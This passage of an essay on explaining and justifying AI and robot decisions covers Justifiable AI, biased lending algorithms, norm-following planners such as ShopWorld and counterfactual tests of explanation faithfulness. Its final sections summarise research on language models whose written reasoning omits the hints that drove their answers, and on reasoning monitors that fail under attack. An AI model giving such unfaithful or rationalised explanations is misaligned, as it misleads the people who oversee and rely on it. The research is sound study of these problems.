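Their hypothetical model is called Justifiable AI. A black box makes a recommendation, and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. Muralidharan and Savulescu acknowledge that this argument is a post hoc rationalisation and may have nothing to do with how the black box reached its output. Simpler pairs of this kind exist. *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, by Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, mentions image software in which one algorithm identifies a bird as a Western Grebe and another supplies a justification.

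Muralidharan and Savulescu reject the objection that only reliability matters. Suppose algorithm A is right 99% of the time, while B is right 80% of the time but gives arguments. If they disagree, whether we should follow A depends on B's argument. A sound argument may show that this is the one case in a hundred where A is wrong. When B is wrong, its argument will probably contain an invented fact or a bad inference that an expert can spot. Muralidharan and Savulescu concede that people can fall for bad arguments, but think we are better at finding mistakes in other people's reasoning than at producing sound reasoning from scratch, which is why journals use peer review.

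In the main example, *Chemo*, Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few years, but would probably take away his appetite and cause blisters and ulcers in his mouth. Dave comes from a culture that centres on food, and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it with his community. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. The software recommends palliative care, based partly on Dave's ethnic group.

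Palliative care fits Dave's values better, so the software is right to recommend it. But if it gave a process account, Dave would learn that his ethnicity affected the result, and he might well reject the recommendation for that reason. If it gave a justification, he and Susan would be reminded how much he cares about food. Susan had typed Dave's background into the notes herself and then overlooked it, and she could see from the argument what her reasoning had missed.

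As in this case, even good algorithms mostly rely on *proxies*, measurable features that stand in for the ones that matter. An accurate report of how they work may therefore contain only facts that don't justify their decisions. The hospital robot also uses a proxy, because it counts minutes of delay and not urgency. If it really was carrying urgent medicine, the woken patient can better judge whether the trip was right from the rule about urgent medicine than from "four minutes at 2 points each".

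One can make the same point against Justifiable AI. Muralidharan and Savulescu also discuss a real algorithm that allocated health care resources by expected medical spending, a proxy for medical need. At the same level of spending, black patients were sicker than white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their need. Muralidharan and Savulescu say that seeing how it calculated spending did not reveal whether need was the right thing to measure. That is true, but anyone who asks whether spending is a fair substitute for need must first know that the algorithm used spending. A fluent argument that a particular patient needed less help than others would have hidden the algorithm's use of spending.

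### The Bank Loan case

Muralidharan and Savulescu devised a harder case for their own view. Sam, a black man with a credit score of 680, applies for a loan from a bank that uses Justifiable AI. The software recommends refusal on the ground that his score is below 720 and his income falls within a certain bracket. The black box is racist, however, and typically turns away similar white applicants only when their scores are down at 660. Taking the two figures as fixed thresholds, with everything else equal, it produces these results:

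| Credit score | Black applicant | White applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | Refused | Refused |
| 680 | Refused | Accepted |
| 730 | Accepted | Accepted |

Each threshold is reasonable, because a cautious bank might require 720 and a bolder one 660. A banker who sees one file at a time, and doesn't remember the software's answers about the others, will find nothing wrong with any of the refusals.

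On this reading, the reason Sam hears is true. His score did make a difference, because he would have got the loan with a score of 720. But he would also have got it with his actual score if he had been white. So someone can give a real cause of a decision and still leave out the one the listener would most object to.

Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that lending this way is unjust, but deny that transparency is the remedy. They argue that you can't tell whether a procedure is fair by seeing that it uses race. Where past injustice has affected people's wealth and investments, race may help to predict who will repay a loan, even after the software has accounted for income and other known factors. An accurate lending algorithm will then use race, or a stand-in such as an address, and they would still call it procedurally fair, though perhaps unfair in its results. A regular audit of many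 decisions would distinguish Sam's bank from a fair one by showing that it holds some applicants to 720 and others to 660.

They are right that one explanation of one refusal is not enough, and that somebody has to compare cases. But the audit they propose checks whether the justifications are consistent with one another, and the second model can pass it by varying its reasons. It might cite Sam's score, a second black applicant's short employment record and a third's debts, while praising the steady income of a white applicant who also scored 680. No two of these statements conflict. To find the bias, auditors would have to ignore the arguments and count how many applicants of each race with scores between 660 and 720 got a loan.

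Even then, on Muralidharan and Savulescu's own account, the count would not show whether a lender was fair. If an algorithm may fairly use race to predict repayment, a fair lender could also end up with different thresholds for black and white applicants. To tell a fair lender from an unfair one, auditors would need to know what the system was predicting and whether borrowers repaid their loans at the rates it forecast. Muralidharan and Savulescu allow auditors to demand openness about the training data and how the developers tested the system, and deny only that auditors need to look inside it.

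How much it helps to inspect the computation depends on the machine. An auditor might find nothing readable in a network trained on thousands of loan files. An engineer who inspected the hospital robot's planner would quickly see that it has no input for cargo, but an audit of the robot's answers could miss this for months. When the robot carried medicine at night, a second model would generate the answer that urgent medicine comes before quiet hours. When it carried laundry, the answer might be that the wards need clean linen by morning. The hospital would accept both answers, and they wouldn't contradict each other. Only somebody who compared the routes would notice that the robot went the same way whatever it carried.

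This also casts doubt on the claim that the argument for a bad decision will be noticeably bad. Waking the patient may have been right that night, and the argument for it may be sound. The fault is in what the robot would have done with a different load, and an argument about that night need not mention it.

Muralidharan and Savulescu treat the remaining goals similarly. On planning, they note that Sam can't stop being black but can try to keep a good credit score and a decent job, so reasonable standards are easier to live by than the quirks of a flawed algorithm. On challenges, they say that people should contest a decision only if it fails the proper standards, and that Dave would be acting arbitrarily if he changed his priorities on learning that his ethnicity played a part. Some patients would surely disagree. They might accept that the advice was good and still object to software that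 sorted them by ethnic group. On trust, they say we trust a mechanic who will refund a failed repair more than an equally reliable one who won't, and they think a doctor who understands the argument for a treatment can take responsibility in the same way. All three answers assume that a banker or a doctor judges the argument before anything happens.

### Who should write the justification

In a companion paper, *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) agree that a justification is more useful than an explanation to people affected by a decision, but they think humans should generally write the justification. They say machines are good at retrieving facts but not so good at choosing between competing values.

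Babic and colleagues mainly criticise software that builds a simple model of a black box after the fact. Steve, a loan applicant, might learn from one such program, LIME, that a higher income would have got him the loan. LIME fits a straight line to the black box's behaviour near Steve's case, and that line may not fit the next applicant. Babic and colleagues complain that such programs are meant to give the motivating reason for a decision but fail to, while a justification is meant to give only normative reasons.

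They compare this with the work of an appeal judge, who considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to work out what actually caused the decision. In a footnote, they make an exception for bribes. This is a large exception, because it shows that the actual cause of a decision can matter even when the written reasons are flawless.

In another example from Babic and colleagues, software ranks 100 patients waiting for kidneys. It puts the 50 white patients, who are in their fifties and in poor health, ahead of the 50 black patients, who are in their twenties and in good health. Tom, who is black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues think any attempt to justify his place should weigh considerations such as need, the chance of a successful transplant and years of life gained, along with the principle that race should not count. They find it hard to see how anyone could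 justify it, unless perhaps a fair lottery had set the order, and even a lottery seems wrong to them for kidneys in ordinary times.

Another of their examples suggests why openness still matters. They imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that marks patients down for driving a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't guarantee trust, because people who learn about the sports car will trust the algorithm less. But those people *ought* to trust it less, and they learned about the sports car because the algorithm was transparent. A justification that dealt only with need and survival would have left the car out. Babic and colleagues favour simple, readable models where they work, but Muralidharan and Savulescu's argument would make such models unnecessary.

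Another argument for this view comes from ordinary life. If a child throws a rock at a window and a parent demands an explanation, the parent wants to know why the child thought it was acceptable, not how the child bent down and moved an arm. That seems right, but an explanation can also give the child's aim, which lies between the arm movements and the justification. Suppose the child says that the house was on fire and people were asleep inside, which would be an excellent justification. If the parent then learns that the child noticed the smoke only after throwing the rock, the parent will feel deceived, even though breaking the window may have been lucky for everyone.

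### When the robot acts on its own

Muralidharan and Savulescu's conclusions are about advisory software, since they define algorithmic decision-making as a process in which software makes recommendations that a human may accept or reject. Babic and colleagues write mostly about predictions and rankings in medicine, law and finance, though they mention automated decisions and weapons. Zerilli and colleagues mean to cover tools that "support or supplant" human reasoning, so their argument extends to decisions made without human involvement, but their examples are official decisions about people, not the actions of machines that move among people. In Günther and Kasirzadeh's aircraft case, by contrast, the system operated the controls itself.

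The difference matters most for Muralidharan and Savulescu's argument about fair procedures. They describe a banker who refuses a loan to Shyam, an Indian man with a score of 680, because the bank requires 700 from everybody. Suppose the banker was using Justifiable AI, which cited the 700 rule, while the black box applied a hidden threshold of 710 to Indian applicants. By chance, no Indian applicant had a score between 700 and 710. Muralidharan and Savulescu say the procedure was still fair, because the banker made the decisions and applied 700 to everyone. If an Indian applicant with 705 had applied, the banker would have seen that the recommendation didn't fit the rule and could have made the loan anyway.

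This argument is good as long as there is a banker. The stated reason becomes the real reason because a person reads it, agrees with it and acts on it. If the bank replaces the banker with software that issues the refusals, then 710 is the rule, and the applicant with 705 doesn't get a loan. The hospital robot is in the same position, because nobody read the sentence about urgent medicine, agreed with it and then sent the robot past the ward. The planner's sum was the whole decision, so by Muralidharan and Savulescu's reasoning the sum itself has to be fair.

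An argument also loses its value as a check when people hear it only after the decision has been carried out. Susan reads the case for palliative care before she treats Dave, so she can reject it if it's bad. The patient hears the robot's reason only after waking up. If the reason is bad, a complaint might lead to a better robot next month, but the patient has already lost the night's sleep. When a self-driving car has to swerve, nobody has time to weigh an argument first.

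The hospital could put a person back into the process by having staff approve the robot's way of choosing routes before it starts work. But the staff would be approving a policy for every load and every night, so they would learn very little from a justification for a single trip. They would need to know how the robot treats laundry as well as medicine.

### Robots that look for reasons before they act

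Another option is to have a second program do the checking, as Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) propose in *Reasonable Machines* for autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they start from the idea that people often act on intuition and find their reasons later, and that society tolerates this if both the action and the reasons meet its standards. They treat an opaque network as the machine's intuition and think it can remain opaque if the system can produce acceptable reasons afterwards.

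The paper suggests two ways to produce the reasons. One is an "ethico-legal governor", a separate program that applies formal logic to rules supplied by a regulator. It takes a decision or an intended action from the black box and searches for a justification under those rules. The other is a second neural network, a "reasoning net", trained on legal and ethical cases. This network would be as opaque as the black box, but the paper treats that as less of a problem if its reasons consistently comply with the rules. The paper is a research manifesto, so it describes what such systems should do and reports no tests of one.

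If the second network only gives justifications, it has the same weakness as Justifiable AI, and no doctor or banker vouches for it. The governor is more promising because Benzmüller and Lomfeld also want it to control what the machine does. Suppose a hospital robot has a governor with the rule that only urgent medicine may pass the ward during quiet hours. If the planner proposes the direct route past the ward for a load of laundry, the governor finds no justification and blocks it, so the robot takes the detour. If the robot is carrying urgent medicine, the governor finds a justification and lets it through. "Urgent medicine comes before quiet hours" would then be a true account of why the robot was allowed past the ward, though the planner would still have proposed that route to save time.

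Benzmüller and Lomfeld also suggest training the first network on the reasons, so that its outputs gradually match them. This would address Peters's complaint that an explanation program leaves the black box unchanged. Peters doubts that developers would want this, because they use black boxes for their accuracy, and forcing one to follow simple reasons may make it less accurate. For the hospital robot, that would mean delivering laundry four minutes late.

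However, a governor that searches for a justification can approve too much. If the hospital's rules also require clean linen on the wards by morning, the governor may find the laundry trip justified too, and the robot will wake the patient. To prevent this, the hospital would have to decide which rules take priority, and make the governor block any route that breaks a higher-priority rule to follow a lower-priority one.

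## Third view: cite only the norms that made the decision

A hospital that has ranked its rules for a governor could give the ranked rules to the planner instead. The robot would then use them to choose its route, and it could truthfully cite them to anyone it woke. Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University argue that social robots should work this way, and they have helped write software that does. They agree with the second view that people who object to an action want to hear about norms, but they think a robot should cite a norm only if it used that norm in deciding what to do.

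### Sounding like a good person

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Philosophers have discussed a moral version, in which the judge asks about right and wrong, and the machine passes if its answers could have come from a person. Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that this is a poor way to evaluate a robot, because it tests imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, or by giving bad reasons that sound human. The test also makes human behaviour the standard, even for a machine that could do better.

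The hospital robot would do well in such a test. "Urgent medicine comes before quiet hours" is what a porter would say, and a judge who read only the transcript couldn't tell that the planner has no input for cargo.

Arnold and Scheutz instead propose that designers represent the norms explicitly and make the robot decide by them, so that somebody can verify in advance how its reasoning will shape its behaviour. The hospital robot would fail this check before it was deployed.

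### Causes, purposes and norms

In 2021, Arnold and colleagues turned this idea into a standard for explanations. Under it, a social robot's answers must be accurate about what caused an action, what it was for, and which norms constrained it.

Arnold and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophy of science to show that a description may predict a robot's behaviour without giving its cause. If you know the angle of the sun, you can work out the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. They are replying to the follower of Dennett, who would accept any account of a robot's wants that predicts what it does. They grant that prediction may be all people need for some joint tasks, but they wouldn't call it an explanation.

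A robot can meet the causal standard without mentioning a norm. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes a robot that runs memory exercises in which the user repeats a sequence of symbols. If a caregiver asks why it ended the task instead of repeating the sequence, the robot can answer that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower it would have repeated the sequence. The caregiver then knows what caused the decision, but not why a frustrated user should stop rather than get help.

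People who know the purpose of a robot's action can tell what it would do in other circumstances. A robot looking for a ball in one corner of a room, for instance, would have looked in the opposite corner if somebody had put the ball there. Norms matter most when a robot seems to have failed. Suppose a robot with a low battery stops short of its charging station because a child is in the way. Unless it mentions the child, people will think it simply failed to recharge.

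Arnold and colleagues insist that the norms must be "genuine guides within a system's architecture". Otherwise, they write, a sentence like "I'm sorry if I've hurt you, I'm just trying to help" becomes "crass and manipulative", because nothing connects the norm to how the robot chooses. They worry less about "I'm sorry", which is only a figure of speech, than about "help" if nothing in the software represents helping.

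The sentence changes what the listener does, so "manipulative" is a fair word even if the designer only wanted the robot to be polite. A patient who hears about urgent medicine will probably drop the complaint, and the hospital will lose a report that might have led somebody to look at the planner.

Arnold and colleagues also deny that citing norms frees anyone from responsibility. In reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, they say that explicit norms are easier to trace in a robot's design. They contrast this with a case in Pittsburgh, where a delivery robot waiting to cross a road blocked the dropped kerb that a student in a wheelchair needed. The designers promised to change the robot's map. But the robot had no concept of blocking someone's way, so people could deal with the problem only after it had happened.

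### Two rules for a shopping robot

In ShopWorld, the Tufts researchers' main example, the shopping robot can afford the glasses or the watch its owner wants, but not both. It can pick things up, put them down, buy them and leave, whether or not it has paid.

The robot has two rules, which the researchers write in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens over time:

∀x. F(holding(x) ∧ leftStore)

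∀x. G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)

Here x stands for an object in the store, ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". F means that something is true now or at some later step, and G means that it is true now and at every later step. The first rule therefore requires that, for every object, the robot is at some point outside the store holding it. The second requires that the robot is never outside the store holding an object it hasn't bought.

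In ordinary logic, a statement about every object is false if it fails for one of them. The researchers' version counts how many objects it fails for, so leaving without the watch breaks the first rule once, and leaving empty-handed breaks it twice.

Each rule also has a priority and a weight. The robot never breaks a higher-priority rule to satisfy a lower-priority one, however often it has to break the lower one as a result. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a guest at a party whose name you keep forgetting. However often that happened, you wouldn't commit murder to spare yourself the embarrassment. When rules have equal priority, the robot multiplies the number of violations of each by its weight and prefers the smaller result. In ShopWorld, the rule against shoplifting has priority 1, the rule about leaving with everything has priority 0, and both have a weight of 1.

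| Plan | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one object and leave with it | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy one object and steal the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |

The robot first compares the plans by the number of objects stolen, which rules out the last two. Of the remaining plans, buying one object leaves the fewest behind, so the robot chooses that. Either object would do, and in the researchers' example it buys the glasses. If the two rules had equal priority, buying one object and stealing the other would score 1, the same as buying one and leaving the other behind, and the robot might do either.

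*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes a planner that turns each rule into a small state machine, which tracks events and detects when the robot has definitely kept or broken the rule. The planner then searches the combined states of the shop and these machines for the plan with the best record of keeping the rules.

The hospital could write similar rules. The most important might be that urgent medicine arrives by its deadline, the next that the robot never passes a ward during quiet hours, and the least important that laundry arrives quickly. During quiet hours, the robot would then always detour around the ward with laundry, and it would take urgent medicine past the ward only if the detour would make the medicine late. "Urgent medicine comes before quiet hours" would be true of this robot.

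With strict priorities, though, this robot would wake every ward in the building to stop one dose from arriving a minute late. If the hospital finds that excessive, it has to give the two rules equal priority and choose weights, for example by counting one late dose as much as ten disturbed wards. To answer faithfully, the robot would then have to mention that number, or at least admit that it had traded one rule against the other. The patient would again get something like "5 against 8", although the numbers would now count things the patient cares about.

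### How the robot answers "why"

When someone asks the shopping robot a "why" question, the program turns it into a formula and checks whether the question's premise is true. If the question is "Why didn't you buy anything?", the program finds a purchase in the record and replies, "I bought the glasses."

If a question's premise is true, the program looks for a possible plan that would have made it false. No such plan exists for "Why didn't you buy everything?" because the robot had too little money, so it replies that buying everything was impossible.

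If such a plan exists, the program looks for the best one. To do this, it temporarily adds a rule that outranks all the others and requires the robot to do what the questioner had in mind, then plans again. It compares the result with what the robot actually did.

Arnold and colleagues illustrate this last case with the question "Why did you not leave the store while holding everything?" The robot answers that it could have, "but that would have broken more important rules". Asked how it would have done it, the robot says it would have picked up both objects, bought the watch and left. Asked which rules it would have broken, it says it would have left with glasses it hadn't bought. Asked how that would have been worse, it answers that this "is worse than not leaving the store while holding the watch".

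The robot first states the norm in one sentence, and people who want the plan can ask for it. A live display of a plan starts with the steps instead. Arnold and colleagues favour short first answers because people near a robot often have little time. A hospital robot in a corridor may only need to say "This is for the fourth floor" or "This is an emergency".

For each rule that a plan breaks, the program also stores the smallest set of facts that would prove the violation. For the stolen glasses, these facts are that at the third step the robot has left the store, is holding the glasses and hasn't bought them. The robot doesn't yet include these facts in its replies, but Kasenberg and colleagues say it could.

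The program also derives its wording from the formulas. Designers supply phrases for the terms, such as "I am holding x", and the program assembles them into a sentence about not leaving the store with anything unbought. If somebody edits the rule, the sentence changes accordingly.

The robot can also admit that it had no reason. When asked why it bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided buying them, and "that would not have broken more important rules". It would have bought the watch instead. A program that searched for acceptable reasons might have given the owner's need to see as its reason for buying the glasses.

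People can also try out different rules. If somebody says "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything" and asks the robot what it would have done, it replies that it would just have left. Changing a rule in this way is the test for a faithful answer, and anybody can run it by talking to the robot. Saying "Make it so" then makes the change real. In the published dialogues, the robot agrees to every change, so anyone who used it outside a laboratory would first have to decide whose orders it should follow.

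### The ShopWorld user study

*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* reports a test of these answers. The researchers recruited 90 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and got usable data from 89. Each person read five short dialogues with the shopping robot. The dialogues had three versions, and each person saw only one version.

The first version used the system's own replies. In the second, which the researchers wrote by hand, the robot gave vague answers such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules" and never said what the rules or the alternative were. The third had the same content as the first but inserted the formulas almost unchanged, so the robot talked about the rule "For every thing, eventually leave the store and holding thing".

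After each dialogue, people rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. The table compares the system's own replies with the other two versions.

| Statement | Against vague answers | Against raw formulas |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate" | Higher (p < .001) | Higher (p < .001) |
| "I understand how the robot makes decisions" | Higher (p = .001) | Higher (p < .001) |
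| "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way" | No clear difference (p = .060) | Higher (p = .004) |

The researchers conclude that their system beat both alternatives on trust, but the figures clearly support this only for the comparison with raw formulas.

The results show that people prefer norms in readable English, with some detail, to vague or garbled answers, but not that it helps if those are the norms the robot actually used. Readers would presumably have rated the same dialogues just as highly if somebody had written them for a robot with no rules. Arnold and Scheutz themselves make this objection to the moral Turing test. Also, no group read an account of how the robot computed its decisions. And people rated their own understanding, though viewers of the plain R5 video had badly overestimated theirs.

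Kasenberg and colleagues later cautioned that the study doesn't support the algorithm that works out the explanations, because the versions differed mainly in wording.

### Applying a stated reason to a new case

Another experiment tested whether people could use what a robot had told them. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that can follow any of three ethical principles. Under deontology, as the paper defines it, a plan may not contain any action that is bad in itself. Under utilitarianism, the plan must end in a state at least as good as any other the robot could reach. Under do-no-harm, the plan must not cause anything bad that is true when it ends.

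The program can rewrite a planning problem so that only permissible plans remain. For deontology, it deletes the bad actions. When somebody asks why the robot did one thing rather than another, the program makes a second plan that includes the alternative, then explains why each plan is or isn't permissible under the principle.

In the experiment, people first read the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a man pulls a lever to send it down another track, where it would kill one. They then read a robot's verdict on pulling the lever, with a reason drawn from one of the three principles. Finally, they read about a man who could stop a trolley only by pushing somebody off a bridge into its path, and rated how likely the robot was to reach various verdicts on the push. The researchers recruited 300 people and analysed the answers of 245, excluding those who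 took less than 3 minutes or more than 30.

The robot said that the man could pull the lever under both deontology and utilitarianism. Its deontological reason was that pulling a lever isn't inherently bad, and its utilitarian reason was that saving five lives is better than saving one. People who had read the deontological reason thought the robot much less likely to approve of pushing somebody off the bridge than people who had read the utilitarian one (p < .0001). Both groups had seen the same verdict on the lever, so Krarup and colleagues infer that they were using the reason. Spelling out the alternative, as in "Alternatively, the man can refrain from pulling the lever", made no significant difference.

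This supports the third view better than the trust ratings do. People apply a robot's stated reason to situations the robot hasn't mentioned. If a speech module picked that reason because it sounded good, they will expect the wrong things, as the woken patient would when it came to laundry. The evidence is thin, since the experiment used a single pair of dilemmas and the robot only gave advice about imaginary cases.

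Krarup and colleagues' system could also serve the second view, because the person asking chooses the principle. In their main example, a planner that follows do-no-harm leaves the lever alone. The user, a railway conductor, asks whether pulling it would be permissible under utilitarianism, and learns that it would, because it saves more lives. The program could also take a plan made without using any principle and report that it satisfies do-no-harm. That justification would be correct, but on the third view the robot couldn't cite do-no-harm as a reason, because the principle played no part in the planning.

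### Robots that learn their reasons

So far, people have had to write the norms. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a robot that could learn them. Dargasz built a prototype of such a design in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

Dargasz's simulated robot has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. It might knock people into the dangerous water below, and people sometimes fall in by themselves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer could add a penalty for pushing people in and a reward for rescuing them. The robot would then settle any conflict between the two duties by adding up the expected penalties and rewards, and nobody would have told it directly which duty came first.

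Dargasz gives the robot a separate list of reasons, each linking a fact to a duty. For example, if somebody is in the water, the robot should rescue them, and if somebody is on the bridge, it should make sure not to push them off. A ranking determines which duty takes priority when the robot can't fulfil both.

The robot learns this list from a "moral judge", who could be a group of people with a stake in what it does. If the robot drives past a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds that reason to the list. The judge's feedback can also correct the ranking. The design separates deciding on a duty from carrying it out. For example, a filter can block moves that would push somebody into the water, while a trained network steers the robot during a rescue.

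This view lets a robot run by a learned network give a true reason for a decision, even if nobody can tell from the network why it turns left. For example, the robot can say that it abandoned its delivery because somebody was in the water, since it would have carried on otherwise.

Dargasz argues that the robot's actions are morally justifiable if its reasoning is sound. That condition is hard to meet with a fixed ranking. A robot that ranks rescue first would choose it even when the swimmer was probably beyond help and the person on the bridge would probably drown. Dargasz notes that people's intuitions shift with these odds. The first tests were promising but exposed limitations. The moral judge was another program following fixed rules, so the tests don't show how well the robot would learn from people who disagree or change their minds.

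### Limits

ShopWorld is much simpler than a hospital. Nothing there happens by chance, and the robot can see everything and knows exactly what each action will do. The planner can handle chance, but the question-answering program can't, because it has to compare what happened with one definite alternative. Suppose the hospital robot takes a detour that is usually quick and gets stuck behind a bed. The direct route might have been clear, or it might have been blocked too. Kasenberg and colleagues say it is unclear how a robot should explain itself when it breaks a rule through bad luck.

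*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes a program that explains the actions of vehicles. When asked what would have happened if a vehicle had stopped, for example, the program samples possible futures from a probabilistic model and picks one in which the vehicle stops. It then explains the vehicle's actions by its goals and the mechanisms behind them. A norm-following robot could perhaps do something similar, but it would often have to say that an alternative would *probably* have broken a more important rule.

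The program also assumes the robot always finds the best plan, so it never checks whether the alternative was better. The robot can say that an alternative was worse, no better or impossible, but not that it made a mistake, which is often what the person complaining suspects. If the robot misread the price of the watch, it would tell its owner that buying both things had been impossible. It wouldn't mention the price, because the program doesn't work out why something is impossible.

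Adding rules slows the planner down, because it may have to consider every combination of the small machines' states. Twenty rules with two states each could produce over a million combinations for every state of the building. In their poster about this work, Kasenberg and colleagues describe the planner as "impractical for nontrivial domains".

Conversation with the robot is also limited. People have to phrase their questions in particular ways, and those who don't know how may get no useful answer. The robot explains itself only when asked, and it doesn't adapt its explanations to what the listener already knows. A language model could now translate loosely worded questions into formulas, but if it mistranslated one, the robot would accurately answer a different question from the one the person asked.

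A deeper limit is that people write the norms by hand, so the robot can cite only the rules that somebody thought to write. If it blocked an aisle and a customer objected, it would report that it could have moved without breaking a more important rule. This is more useful than an invented excuse because it shows that a rule is missing, but it won't satisfy the customer. The robot also can't defend the rules it does have. It can say that theft is worse than going home without the watch, but its only basis for this is a priority that somebody assigned.

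The terms in the rules also depend on how people apply them. In the hospital, "urgent" would probably mean that someone in the pharmacy had ticked a box. If busy staff ticked it for everything, the robot would wake a patient while delivering vitamin tablets and explain that it was carrying urgent medicine. Its answer would be faithful, because the label did decide the route, even though the delivery wasn't urgent.

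The third view would also exclude many capable robots, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Arnold and colleagues accept this, writing that some systems may not be suitable for very social settings, at least without a person alongside who can say with more authority what the system can and can't do. They say people in a street or a hospital room deserve better than a "mere rationalization or slogan". They don't ask the same of every machine. A chess program only has to win, and a Mars rover may not need to explain itself to engineers who already understand it in detail.

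This position is consistent, but it could leave patients worse off. A hospital might have to reject a learned robot that rarely wakes anybody and use a rule-based one that wakes them more often but can explain why. The patients might reasonably prefer the quieter robot. A human companion wouldn't help much either if the companion knew no more than the patient about why the network chose that corridor.

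The hospital could instead keep the learned robot and have it cite no norms. The robot could still truthfully say what it was carrying, where it was going and whom to call with a complaint. Some learned robots can now state reasons for their decisions, but before using those reasons, the hospital would have to find out whether they affected the choice of route.

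## Do the norms a robot states match what caused its decision?

The hospital can find out by running the test that its original planner failed. It would replace the urgent medicine with laundry, keep everything else the same, and check whether the robot takes another route.

### Changing one fact

Suppose the hospital has replaced the planner with a learned network that explains each trip in a sentence. Engineers record the conditions on 100 nights and simulate each night twice, once with urgent medicine on board and once with laundry. The robot takes the direct route past the ward in 96 of the medicine runs and 95 of the laundry runs. After every medicine run past the ward, it explains that urgent medicine comes before quiet hours.

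Urgency did not cause the robot's choice of route. The two totals are close, and because the engineers ran each night with both loads, they can also compare individual nights. The robot took the detour on only 5 laundry runs, so there are at most 5 nights on which it carried medicine past the ward but would have taken laundry another way. Its explanation was therefore false on at least 91 of the 96 nights. A robot that followed the rule would have passed the ward about as often with medicine but hardly ever with laundry.

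The engineers can use the same method to find the real cause. If they shorten the detour from four minutes to one, and the robot then passes the ward in only 7 of 100 runs with either load, the robot was choosing its route based on travel time. "The detour would have taken four minutes" would then be a faithful answer.

The test is easy to get wrong. A load of laundry weighs more than a box of medicine, so a robot that changes its route might be responding to the weight. A robot may also have two reasons at once, each enough to determine its route. If a broken door blocks the detour, the robot will pass the ward with any load that night, even if it normally follows the rule, so the engineers need to test it on many different nights. The results may also be mixed. If the robot passed the ward in 60 of 100 laundry runs, its explanation would be true on some nights and false on others, and the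 patient couldn't tell which.

### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have run similar tests on people. In one, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they pointed to things like the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected them.

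In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why. On 3 of the 15 trials, however, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People detected no more than about a quarter of these switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

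These explanations are post hoc rationalisations, and the people giving them seem to have believed them. But both experiments used low-stakes choices, and the shoppers couldn't have had a good reason to prefer one of four identical pairs. The results are weaker evidence about a nurse who breaks a rule after thinking about it.

People also overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked people how well they understood how a judge or an algorithm assesses whether a defendant will reoffend. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Among participants who first had to explain the process in detail, the averages were 3.22 and 3.03. Further experiments suggested that people judge their understanding partly by how they would make the decision themselves, and do this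 more for a human than for an algorithm. A robot that cites hospital rules in ordinary English might encourage the same mistake, though Bonezzi and colleagues didn't test one.

### Language models and hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues applied this kind of test to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave the models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A) and wrote reasoning to support it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Such biasing cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

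In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, though much stronger models have since replaced both.

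Written reasoning may be more reliable when a model needs it to solve the task. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) discusses two studies of this. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that if a model can't solve a task without writing out the steps, the real computation has to appear in the text. When they forced a wrong step into the text, the final answer changed to match. Shiromani and Richter (2026) were more pessimistic. They studied programs that monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, in a setting where an attacker could write into that reasoning. These monitors performed well on average, but their performance dropped sharply on the inputs where no other safeguard remained.

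A robot may not need to write anything to steer or close its gripper. If so, Emmons and colleagues' argument does not show that the robot's written reasons are the ones that caused its decision.

### Robots that write their reasons before they move

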